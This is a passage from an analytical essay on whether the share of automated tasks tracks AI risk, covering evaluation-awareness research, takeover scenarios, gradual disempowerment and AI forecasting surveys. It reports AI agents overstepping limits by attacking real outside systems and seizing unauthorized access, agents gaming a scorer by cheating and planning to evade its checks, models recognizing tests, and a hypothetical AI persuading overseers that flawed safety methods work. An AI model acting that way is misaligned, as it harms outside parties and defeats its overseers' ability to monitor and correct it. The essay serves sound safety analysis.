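A low share of automated work doesn't show that AI lacks strategic awareness, either. Developers sell the same general model for all four jobs. If the office used it only for translation, AI would be doing 15% of the work, but that model could still explain how hostile takeovers work.

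### How researchers test for situational awareness

Researchers have measured situational awareness much more than strategic awareness, partly because situational awareness is easier to write questions about. Early results conflicted. According to *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that their models didn't know some basic facts about themselves or their training. Langosco and colleagues then put the same questions to another model, which answered 85% correctly. In 2024, Laine and colleagues introduced the Situational Awareness Dataset, which *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025) describes as having more than 13,000 questions in seven categories.

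Much of the later work is about whether models can tell a test from ordinary use, because those that can might behave better when they think someone is checking. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites a finding by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues that Claude Sonnet 3.7 could recognize tests of its alignment and often understood what they were for. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that larger models are better at detecting tests and that the improvement follows a power law, so each doubling in size multiplies the measured ability by about the same factor.

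*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier to distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts using only a model's internal activity. In all six models studied, when given one prompt of each kind, the classifier could tell which was which more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that the models contain information that separates the two kinds of prompt, but not that they act on it. The paper also notes that developers' reports use different metrics, so readers can't easily compare evaluation awareness in, for example, Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

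Google DeepMind tests whether models can use what they know about their situation. Its researchers (Phuong and colleagues, 2025) argue that to cause severe harm by sabotaging code, research or people's decisions, a model would need basic situational awareness and stealth as good as that of the most skilled humans. Stealth means acting without overseers noticing. In the company's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the model solved three of eleven situational awareness challenges and one of four stealth challenges. The company called this approach to misalignment exploratory, but the 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* gives the two abilities a tracked level of their own. A task share gives such skills almost no weight, so a model could solve every challenge without directly raising the share.

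### Knowing that a system is real and attacking it anyway

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that outside companies installed, while repeatedly writing in its reasoning that it was in a simulation.

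Anthropic later showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, without the preceding history. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly read the evidence that way in only about 1% of its steps. It treated what it saw as part of the simulation in 72% of steps and ignored the question in the other 27%. Mythos 5 could therefore recognize a real system but mostly failed to use that ability during the incident. This is much like the difference between Carlsmith's two conditions, having an accurate model of the world and using it to plan.

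Anthropic replayed the incident from the point at which Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, and added signs that the system was real. These signs changed the model's statements more than its actions. It said that its target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it took the harmful step about 45% of the time with or without them. It abandoned that route only when a message explicitly identified the system as live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to carry out the same plan in 22% of replays.

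It is hard to know what Mythos 5 believed. It admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when the question was described as private, and in 13% otherwise. When Anthropic first described three of the cases in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it thought the models had attacked real targets because they mistook those targets for part of the exercise. In September it said it had relied too heavily on the models' own statements, and concluded that their reasoning was biased toward continuing.

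Two other models made different mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company, but assumed the exercise allowed the attack because the company was reachable and shared a name with the fictional target. It became much less likely to proceed when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack. An internal research model checked whether its surroundings were real and wrongly concluded that it was in a copy of the entire internet. It stopped when it discovered its mistake, but in most replays it continued.

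All these exercises asked a model to retrieve a hidden piece of information, so it could only succeed or fail. If all three models had succeeded, they would have had the same score, even though one had explained away the evidence, one had misunderstood its permission and one had drawn the wrong conclusion from its own checks. These differences matter for preventing another incident. Clearer rules about authorization might have stopped Opus 4.7, but Mythos 5 sometimes continued despite a direct reminder of its limits. It stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, and 40% of the time when the reminder came three steps earlier.

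The incidents are weaker evidence of strategic awareness. Mythos 5 looked for money and online accounts because it needed them for its plan, so it understood what such resources make possible. But Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond the exercise or tried to evade oversight.

Here, concluding that it was in a test gave Mythos 5 an excuse to behave worse, whereas researchers usually worry that a model will behave better if it recognizes a test. Anthropic suggests that models may tend to conclude this because so much of their training takes place in simulated environments. In simulated versions of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after saying that their surroundings were fake. They were right, so the test can't establish how they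 would act if they were convinced that the targets were real. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also reports that its newer models still sometimes show biased reasoning, though much less often than older ones.

### Agents that studied their scorer

OpenAI's agents paid much closer attention to being tested, but they misunderstood the test. In July 2026, the company ran a cybersecurity evaluation in which each agent was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on roughly 1,300 records of what agents did and thought.

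Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. Within hours they had found the answers by cheating, but they didn't submit them because they thought the scorer would read their records and disqualify them. According to METR, OpenAI's scorer didn't check the records, and submitting those answers would have earned a perfect score. The agents instead spent days looking for ways to get past the check they expected.

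The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that search. METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It found that 97 were interested in information about the scorer or access to it, and that this was the main motive for about 60. About 30 mainly wanted solutions or other agents' records. METR didn't have time to check the classifications closely, so the figures are approximate.

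A score would have been badly misleading about these agents. If they had submitted their answers, they would have passed tasks that nobody could solve as intended, whereas honestly giving up would have been recorded as a failure. Either way, the score would not have shown that the agents knew they were in a test, had a detailed theory of how it worked and planned around that theory for days. Their situational awareness strongly affected their behavior, even though the theory was wrong.

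The agents also showed some understanding of power. In the sample of 100, 66 had a broader interest in gaining shared infrastructure or login details, which are useful for many purposes. One agent became a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments. It appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little working time left and persuaded those agents to run experiments that might ruin their own chances of success. Project managers and chiefs of staff use similar skills, but nobody had assigned the agents such a job.

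But the agents gave much less thought to the people in charge. They often recognized that the attack was outside their task, and a few held back for ethical reasons. One asked the others whether it could email a researcher for access to data, but dropped the idea when another objected that this would be manipulative. Yet METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. Agents often reasoned about getting past automated checks but very rarely about hiding from people, although METR couldn't rule out that its searches had missed more serious deception.

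Early on July 12, a large fraction of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that METR's analysis identified as the attack's most important coordinators. METR thinks an outside process probably shut them down. Activity then fell sharply, and Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day. The agents would probably have prepared for this if they had thought as hard about Carlsmith's question of being turned off as they had about the scorer.

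## Can a catastrophe come before most work is automated, or without an AI agent?

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while people still did most of the world's paid work. If AI can cause serious harm that early, the year it can do 90% of tasks may be a poor deadline for safety work, because people could make the decisive mistake when it can do 30%.

### A point of no return

In 2020, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo made a similar argument about world economic growth in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*. Many people were then using growth to define when transformative AI would arrive. Ajeya Cotra, for example, defined it as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it wherever it was profitable. Kokotajlo thought the date that mattered was the *point of no return*, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk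 from AI. It could come well before any visible disaster, perhaps on the day a company deploys a dangerous system, but he thought people would more likely lose their influence gradually.

Both faster growth and a point of no return would be effects of better AI, and each would follow after a delay. The point of no return comes first if

Cₚ + Lₚ < C₉ + L₉

where Cₚ is the year when AI gains the abilities that can cause a point of no return and Lₚ is the number of years until they do. C₉ and L₉ are the same quantities for growth. Since the abilities may differ and so may the delays, Kokotajlo puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects the two events to come together. He thinks the point of no return is reasonably likely to come before growth speeds up, but accepts that it could also come at the same time or years later.

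In one of his scenarios, an AI takes political or military power before it has much effect on the economy. The skills needed for politics or war may be easier to develop than those needed to speed up the entire world economy. New abilities also tend to appear first in very expensive systems. AI has to be cheaper than workers to replace them by the million, but a single system that cost a million dollars a day could still direct a political faction. Taking power can also be faster than changing the economy. Cortés conquered Mexico in two years, and companies may need longer than that to design new products and build factories.

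Another scenario requires much less of the AI, which only has to neutralize its opposition. If its developers relied on a defective safety method, the AI would have to persuade powerful people that the method worked and that those asking for more safeguards are paranoid. Plenty of respected people would already be saying so, and the AI could support them. In 2020 Kokotajlo described the opposition as a tiny group of researchers who wrote blog posts. An AI would have more people to persuade now that outside evaluators such as METR investigate incidents inside the leading companies.

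Kokotajlo cites European colonial conquest as a precedent. On his reading, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies by 1700 and dominated the oceans, and the rest of the world could do little to reverse this. Yet world output was still following roughly the same trend as in antiquity. The industrial revolution began around 1760, and growth did not pick up strongly until around 1850. Measuring the share of tasks that technology could do would also have missed the Europeans' advantage, because their ships and guns could do almost none of the farm work that occupied most people.

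He warns against relying heavily on the analogy, since other episodes might fit AI as well or better. The conquerors' history supports the claim that an advantage in a few skills can decide who holds power. But the conquerors were people with ambitions of their own, so their history can't show that AI with such an advantage would try to use it.

### From growth to task shares

How much of this argument applies to a task share depends on whether the share measures capability or deployment. If the milestone is that AI *has replaced* half of all workers, almost all of the argument applies, because the need for factories and the caution of managers delay that milestone just as they delay growth.

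Defining the milestone as AI being able to do the work, whether or not it is being used, removes most of the wait for adoption. Suppose AI becomes able to do most cognitive tasks in 2029, but companies take five years to make full use of it, so growth speeds up in 2034. Suppose also that an AI able to neutralize its critics appears in 2030 and succeeds in 2031. The point of no return then comes three years before growth speeds up but two years after the capability milestone, so a forecaster watching capability would have some warning. Kokotajlo describes a case much like this, in which the inventions that could speed up growth exist for several years before the dangerous AI does but reach the economy too late.

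His point about cost applies only to some definitions. An AI that costs a million dollars a day can't meet the surveys' standard of doing work more cheaply than people. It could still satisfy Davidson's definition of AGI, which doesn't depend on the cost of each copy.

Whichever share of work a definition uses, AI may learn the tasks that give power before or after it learns most other tasks. Kokotajlo considers the objection that some growth should come first, because there are many more ways to be economically useful than to cause a point of no return. He replies that faster growth requires automating an unusually large share of human tasks, say 30%, and that by then AI might well be able to do enough tasks to make at least one point of no return possible.

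This reply is reasonable, but it depends on how many routes to a point of no return there are and how many skills each one takes. As a toy model, suppose there are ten separate routes, each requiring AI to do three particular tasks, and AI learns tasks in random order. When it can do a share x of all tasks, the chance that at least one route is open is about

1 − (1 − x³)¹⁰.

The chance is 8% when AI can do 20% of tasks, 24% when it can do 30%, and 91% when it can do 60%. If each route requires six tasks instead of three, the chance falls to below 1% when AI can do 30% of tasks and to 38% when it can do 60%.

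In practice, tasks are not automated in random order. AI became good at writing software early, partly because a program can check the results, and hacking and AI research both rely on that skill. Running a political faction is much less like writing software. Catastrophes that depend mostly on code may therefore become possible sooner than the toy model implies, and political ones later.

### A few tasks that give power

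Carlsmith's condition of advanced capability requires much less than most task-automation definitions do, because AI has to beat the best humans only at some tasks that give power, such as hacking. AI has to do nearly all of the work in those tasks, but many smaller systems can share that work. Carlsmith also points out that AI could disempower humanity without the economy growing at any particular rate.

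He set the bar low on purpose, to include any AI whose attempts to gain power were worth taking seriously. Some systems that meet it might pose little threat, even together. He doubts that any capability threshold could be both necessary and sufficient for danger, partly because the tasks that give power change with technology and society. For example, finding software flaws gives more power in a country that runs its banks and electrical grid on software than in one that doesn't.

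Wage data give a rough idea of how little such tasks may count in a share weighted by pay. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) lists employment and average pay for May 2025. Two of its occupations come close to hacking and AI research: information security analysts, who protect computer systems, and computer and information research scientists. Multiplying each occupation's employment by its average pay gives its total pay.

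| Occupation | Employees | Average pay | Total pay | Share of all wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information security analysts | 190,650 | $132,510 | $25.3 billion | 0.23% |
| Computer and information research scientists | 37,200 | $153,930 | $5.7 billion | 0.05% |
| **Both** | **227,850** | | **$31.0 billion** | **0.29%** |
| All occupations | 155,495,730 | $69,770 | $10,849 billion | 100% |

If AI took over both occupations entirely, a share weighted by these wages would rise by only about 0.003, for example from 0.600 to 0.603. By the rule in Davidson's footnote, automating that much work would directly raise output by 0.3% to 0.9%. The indirect effect could be far larger, since AI that did all AI research might rapidly improve itself, but the share wouldn't rise further until AI could do more tasks.

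The figure depends heavily on which occupations one includes. Software developers, who do much of the work of building AI, earn another 2.3% of wages. Adding scientists (1.3%) and architects and engineers (2.6%) brings the total to about 6.5%. That is less than a third of Davidson's 20% milestone, even with a list generous enough to include landscape architects and food scientists.

The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics data exclude the self-employed and military occupations, so they miss both freelance and military hackers. They also exclude some bonuses, which may matter for AI researchers. Davidson's measure covers only cognitive work, so the same jobs would have somewhat more weight in it.

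More importantly, a job's pay doesn't measure how much power its skills would give an AI. Most security analysts protect an employer's network, and AI that did this as well as an average analyst wouldn't meet Carlsmith's condition. The calculation also doesn't show that AI will master these jobs before others. An AI that outperformed the best human hackers could probably do a good deal of other software work too, so the share would probably be well above 0.3% by then. The figure does show that gaining these skills would itself barely change the share, which could in principle reach 99.7% without AI being able to do either job.

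### Codebreaking and call centers in late 2026

Events in late 2026 partly fit Kokotajlo's expectation that dangerous abilities could arrive before economic change. In December, OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies support a faster move to "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics, and plan to switch their own systems in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now.

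Progress had been quick. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published in July 2026, describes how researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to find a much better attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither discovery affected systems in use. Just over four months later, OpenAI and Anthropic reported weaknesses in cryptography that people rely on every day. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks* reports that the companies said these were not an immediate threat to the public, but that the US National Security Agency called such discoveries a "significant threat".

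The economy looked much more ordinary. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports that output per hour rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. That is slightly below the average since late 2019, which The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) gives as 2.2% a year. The average from 2007 to 2019 was 1.5%. Growth in the third quarter alone was faster, at an annual rate of 3.6%, but quarterly figures vary a lot.

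Call centers are a more direct test, because answering customers is an obvious job for a chatbot. Global call center employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*. It has fallen year over year in each of the last eight quarters. Before that, it had not fallen year over year since 2009. But the Philippine outsourcing industry, which includes many call centers, employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and is still growing, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026).

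AI made discoveries that worried an intelligence agency when call centers had shed about one job in nineteen. This is good evidence that growth and employment can lag behind dangerous abilities, but much weaker evidence that those abilities arrive before AI can do a large share of tasks. The discoveries show what unreleased models could do in a laboratory, while the job losses show what businesses had done with released ones. AI may already be able to do far more call center work than it does.

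This was not a point of no return either. Researchers at the companies ran the tests, reported the results to the government and restricted access to them. A group that wanted to read other people's secrets could have used the same discoveries to do so.

### When people supply the goals

Such a group wouldn't need an AI with goals of its own. Carlsmith focuses on power-seeking AI because he thinks other failures are easier to stop. A system that doesn't seek power can do only as much harm as its existing power allows, and it won't resist attempts to contain it. He compares such failures to nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't *trying* to spread.

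This reassurance is much weaker when the system's users are the ones who resist. Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges around 2010, had no goals of its own. Its makers chose the target, studied the machinery and kept the operation secret. Similarly, an AI that designed attacks better than any human team would have advanced capability, and a government or company using it could provide the objectives and the understanding of power.

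In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, a major AI company or government project dismisses the risk from AI and wins the argument using its latest AI tools, which have no goals of their own. He also imagines persuasion tools damaging public debate so badly that people can no longer solve the problems AI creates. In other scenarios, people cause an existential catastrophe by accident or on purpose. He thinks this could be easier than speeding up the world economy, and writes that dozens of actors could already cause such a catastrophe while none could speed up world growth.

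People and their AI tools together make up an APS system in a sense, but the remedies differ from those for an AI system acting on its own. Training AI to follow instructions faithfully does not stop a user who gives it terrible instructions, although training it to refuse some of them might. Police and courts can deal with people, and a conspiracy leaves traces such as messages and payments. People can also direct only so many systems at once. That limit weakens as AI becomes able to work longer without supervision, so autonomy matters even if the AI has no lasting goals.

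Keeping power may take more automation than seizing it. A small group could use a narrow AI tool to break into a rival's systems or disrupt an election while AI still did very little of the world's work. The group would then need soldiers, officials and technicians to govern, and rulers have often fallen when such people stopped obeying. AI that could do those jobs would remove this check. A low share of automated tasks is therefore little protection against an attempted takeover. A successful takeover would be harder to reverse if the share were high, especially if it included physical work such as policing.

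### When replacing people is the danger

People could lose their leverage over companies and governments without anyone plotting to take it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people. Companies have to pay workers, who spend their wages on things they want. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies, which gives them a reason to keep the population healthy, educated and reasonably content. If AI did this work better and more cheaply, these institutions would have less reason to serve people, even if everyone kept the right to vote.

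Kulveit and colleagues expect that as people lose influence in one area, they will lose it in others. Businesses that earned most of their income from AI could use the money to influence laws, and governments that taxed those businesses would have less need to please citizens. Competition would make it hard to avoid relying on AI, because a company that insisted on human decisions might lose to one that let AI decide. They think people could permanently lose their influence over the future this way, without any AI making a sudden bid for power.

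In this account, replacing human labor causes the danger. The share of tasks automated is therefore much more informative about this risk than about power-seeking AI, provided it measures the work AI does rather than the work it could do. If AI could do every job but people still did them all, governments would still depend on workers for taxes. A capability milestone would give early warning, but the harm would grow as AI took over the work.

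Countries that depend on oil revenue offer a partial comparison. Their governments can fund themselves without taxing citizens much, and many are less accountable as a result. Norway, however, was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so institutions that people build while they have leverage can survive some loss of it. But even an oil-rich state needs people to work as teachers and police. Advanced AI and robots might do those jobs too, and no country has experienced that.

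US figures show at most an early sign of such a change. According to The Tribune, workers' share of output was 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947. The share was drifting down long before today's AI, so AI can't be the whole explanation. Workers still receive most of the country's output, and governments and companies still depend heavily on them.

The claim that this loss of leverage would be permanent is also more speculative than the claim that it would happen. Voters who saw their wages disappearing could tax AI companies and share out the proceeds, if they acted while governments still had to listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would coordinate well enough to do this in time, which is largely a political question.

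### Automation under human control

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect people to remain in charge even as AI spreads through the economy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. Researchers first have to invent a method, then companies turn it into useful products, and then organizations change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the last step to be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous.

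"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that as AI takes over tasks, more and more human work will consist of controlling AI by specifying what it should do, monitoring it and checking the results. The paper compares this to industrialization, when machines took over physical labor and people operated and supervised them. If this prediction is right, AI could reach a milestone based on a fixed list of tasks while people still worked full time controlling it.

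Narayanan and Kapoor also separate capability from power. AI gains power over a hospital or an electricity grid when people give it access, and the two expect organizations to demand evidence of reliability before granting much. People can limit a system's permissions, install automatic cutoffs and audit its actions, as they do with other complicated machines, without proof that the AI has good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will greatly outperform trained people at some of the tasks that would give it the most power, such as predicting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interests.

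Their account of adoption fits late 2026 fairly well. Productivity was growing at its usual pace, and Philippine outsourcing companies were still hiring. Their account of power fits less well, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face gained access that nobody had given them. The cryptography findings also challenge the view that AI rarely leaves human experts far behind, because the weaknesses had always been there for specialists to find. Human control was incomplete in both cases, but it did not fail entirely. People probably shut down many of the agents within days, and the AI companies are replacing vulnerable systems before the public faces an immediate threat.

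The future that Narayanan and Kapoor describe may last only as long as controlling AI remains work for people. The Remote Labor Index showed that AI was still a poor judge of finished work in 2026. While that is true, companies have a strong reason to keep people involved, and those people have some leverage. But a critic agent was already improving other agents' work, and AI that supervised well enough would be cheaper than a human supervisor. At that point, this future could turn into the one that worries Kulveit and colleagues, in which every company firmly controls its own AI and most citizens are no longer needed by any of them.

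### "If it wanted to"

Davidson wrote in a report for Open Philanthropy that AI able to replace all human cognitive output could very likely disempower humanity "if it wanted to". He was judging only the AI's ability. AI could also gain that ability long before it can replace all human cognitive output, as Kokotajlo fears.

The "if" leaves open whether the AI would want anything. If separate services with no common aim did the work, the word "it" would have no clear referent. A single agent might want only to finish today's assignment. Even an agent with lasting goals might care about people, or see no good opportunity to act against them.

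Most countries face a similar conditional risk, because their armies could overthrow the government if they tried. The number of soldiers and tanks is a poor guide to which armies will try. It helps more to know whether the officers are loyal, agree with one another and expect to succeed. But even officers with no ambitions of their own can carry out a coup for an ambitious politician.

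## What do AI forecasters track?

Most forecasts of advanced AI concern only what AI will be able to do, and forecasters' answers depend heavily on the wording of the question.

### Two dates for almost the same event

Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts have published three rounds of a survey of AI researchers. They contacted 1,634 authors from two machine-learning conferences for the first round, in 2016, and 21% replied, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* describes the 2023 round, which reached 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading venues in the previous year. Each respondent gave three estimates, such as the chance that AI would reach a milestone within 10, 20 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's estimates and then averaged the curves.

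They asked about two of the milestones described earlier. One is machines that can do "every task" better and more cheaply than people (1,714 answers in 2023). The other is "full automation of labor", which covers every occupation (774 answers).

| Survey | Every task, 50% chance | Full automation of labor, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | About 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

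In 2023, researchers' forecasts put machines that could do "every task" 24 years away and full automation of labor 93 years away, almost four times as far. The 69-year gap is surprising, because a machine that could do every task in a surgeon's day could presumably do the surgeon's job. The ratio is similar at the early end of the forecasts, where researchers gave "every task" a 10% chance by 2027, four years away, and full automation of labor a 10% chance by 2037, 14 years away.

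Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers differ so much. Before the question about labor, respondents estimated when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have made the milestone seem further away. Only the "every task" question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may also have considered physical work only when the question said "occupation", or have imagined employers actually replacing people, despite instructions not to.

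The wording of the question affected forecasts more than new AI releases did. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and the date for "every task" moved 13 years earlier, less than a fifth of the gap between the two milestones. The form of the answer also mattered. Researchers who estimated the chance of "every task" by given years reached 50% at 34 years, while those who named a year for given chances reached it at 17. Ajeya Cotra said in 2026 that changing the definition can double or triple a short forecast, which would turn four years into eight or twelve.

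*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports on a 2019 survey that defined its milestone more precisely, as machines "collectively" able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. The tasks were those in the O\*NET database. "Collectively" still allows for either one general agent or thousands of narrow programs.

The 2023 survey is now three years old. When AlexChalk (2025) asked for something more recent in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, Grace replied that the results of a 2024 round "should be out soon". They don't appear to have come out since, so the 2023 survey is better evidence of how researchers respond to wording than of what they expect today.

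A precise definition helps only if forecasters use it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Cotra described a panel of about ten people whose moderator defined AGI as AI that can do everything humans can do. Seven or eight thought it would more likely than not arrive by 2030. Eight also thought AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years. When Cotra pressed them, some said that AGI had more or less arrived already. They seem to have used their own definitions of AGI instead of the moderator's.

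### Metaculus and the two-hour conversation

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, has had a question about general AI open since 2020. Its definition requires an AI to pass a set of tests and doesn't mention a share of tasks. One test is a two-hour conversation in which judges try to tell the AI from a person. Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, has a copy of the question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, that gives more of the wording. The conversation can include images and audio files, and the AI must be "a single unified software system". The full criteria also require answering exam questions in many fields, solving programming problems and assembling a model car from instructions.

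In 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median forecast of July 2032 from 1,741 forecasters, with the middle half of the combined forecast running from November 2027 to December 2041. By March 2026 the median was September 2032, according to a copy kept by the AI reference site Longterm Wiki. The median moved two months while AI improved a great deal. This may mean that forecasters had already expected the improvement, or that AI had come no closer to passing the hardest remaining test, perhaps the model car.

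The requirement for a single system excludes the four separate services that scored 0.60 in the earlier example, however well they performed. But passing takes only a few hours, so a system with no memory from one day to the next and no goals of its own could qualify. In Manifold's market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders put the chance that the first system to pass won't deserve to be called AGI at 76%. Their doubt is reasonable, though the figure is weak evidence because only a handful of people have traded.

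### A panel that votes

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a monthly survey of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry, along with "superforecasters", who have excellent records on shorter-term questions. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from April and May 2026.

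LEAP defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as the human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100. Assuming it did, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

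People often quote 2050 without mentioning that it assumes AGI will arrive at some point. If there is an 80% chance that AGI ever arrives, and a 50% chance that it arrives by 2050 if it ever does, the overall chance that it arrives by 2050 is only 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which happens around 2057 on a straight line between the 2050 and 2065 figures. This calculation is approximate because the two medians may come from different people.

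The same experts also rated how important AI would be by 2040, using statistician Nate Silver's ten-level scale of technologies' social impact. On average, they gave a 35% chance to the level that includes electricity and a combined 35% to the two levels above it, which start with agriculture. But by the arithmetic above, they gave AGI only about a 20% chance by 2039. So they seem to think AI could become as important as agriculture, roughly Karnofsky's standard for transformative AI, before it can do 90% of non-physical work. Either they don't think transformation requires a high task share, or they answered the two questions inconsistently, as researchers did in the surveys.

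LEAP will count AGI as having arrived when more than half of its panelists agree that it exists. This avoids having to test an AI on thousands of tasks, but forecasters are then predicting when experts will be convinced. The experts could agree years after AI passes the threshold, or too early because a product impressed them.

Readers can also mistake a forecast of votes for a probability. LEAP once asked panelists what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid". The average answer was 23%, which the Forecasting Research Institute first presented as the chance of rapid progress. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* argues that the two differ even for perfect forecasters. A panelist who is certain that progress will be moderate should still answer 23% if they expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. The institute corrected the wording,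 as comments on its *Introducing LEAP* acknowledge.

The wording of a question can greatly change people's estimates of small probabilities. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) reports that changing how the institute asked about extinction in a 2023 survey altered people's estimates by a factor of 750,000.

### When a company would rather keep the AI

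The AI Futures Project publishes a mathematical model of AI progress and revises its forecasts every few months. Its milestones are mostly about AI research. An *Automated Coder* is AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In Cotra's terms, this is parity in coding. A company would rather have a *Superhuman AI Researcher* working alone than the world's best human researchers working without AI. The project's AGI milestone, also called *Top-Expert-Dominating AI*, covers virtually all cognitive tasks.

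The project's August 2026 update, published on the blog of the AI Futures Project, explains a simple way to date the Automated Coder. It starts from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. The waiting time is then

T = d × log₂[(u* − 1)/(u₀ − 1)],

where d is the doubling time, u₀ is today's uplift and u* is the uplift at the milestone. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a doubling time of five months, an uplift of 2 today and an uplift of 20 at the milestone. This gives 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, which leads to spring 2028.

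The forecast depends heavily on today's uplift, which is hard to measure. Anthropic's employees estimated an uplift of 4 in April, which would cut the wait to 13 months. Kokotajlo thought the lowest plausible value was about 1.04, based on a METR study, which would make the wait almost four years. The full model also accounts for AI speeding up the research that improves AI. It uses two other methods as well, one based on METR's time horizons and one on AI companies' revenue, and both gave similar dates. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, thought the model was too confident and gave the Automated Coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030.

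The forecasts changed sharply in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase, or 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. Under even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model, the chance of such a speedup by then had been less than 4%. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all concluded that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, and gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

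These forecasts rely heavily on one uncertain estimate of speedup. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true value were anywhere from 1.3 to 3. But several simpler extrapolations, such as one from the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated, also gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

The AI Futures Project's forecast differs from LEAP's 2050 partly because of definitions. The project assumes that developers go as fast as they technically can, whereas LEAP also requires a commercial product, an affordable price and a majority vote. LEAP's experts also answered half a year before METR's estimate. But these differences probably can't account for the whole gap of more than two decades, and the two groups also expect very different rates of progress.

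### Fifteen questions, sorted by what would settle them

The table below lists fifteen questions from prominent projects that publish their questions. It includes Metaculus's question on general AI, three of the AI Futures Project's milestones, and the main AI forecasts from two LEAP surveys, the second of which is covered in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). A hiring question comes from an earlier survey, in the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Another question comes from the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a 2023 project in which people who disagreed about AI looked for questions that might change their minds. The sample isn't random, and it omits many other Metaculus questions about AI as well as other LEAP surveys on security and AI research.

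| What would settle it | Question | Asked by | Latest forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
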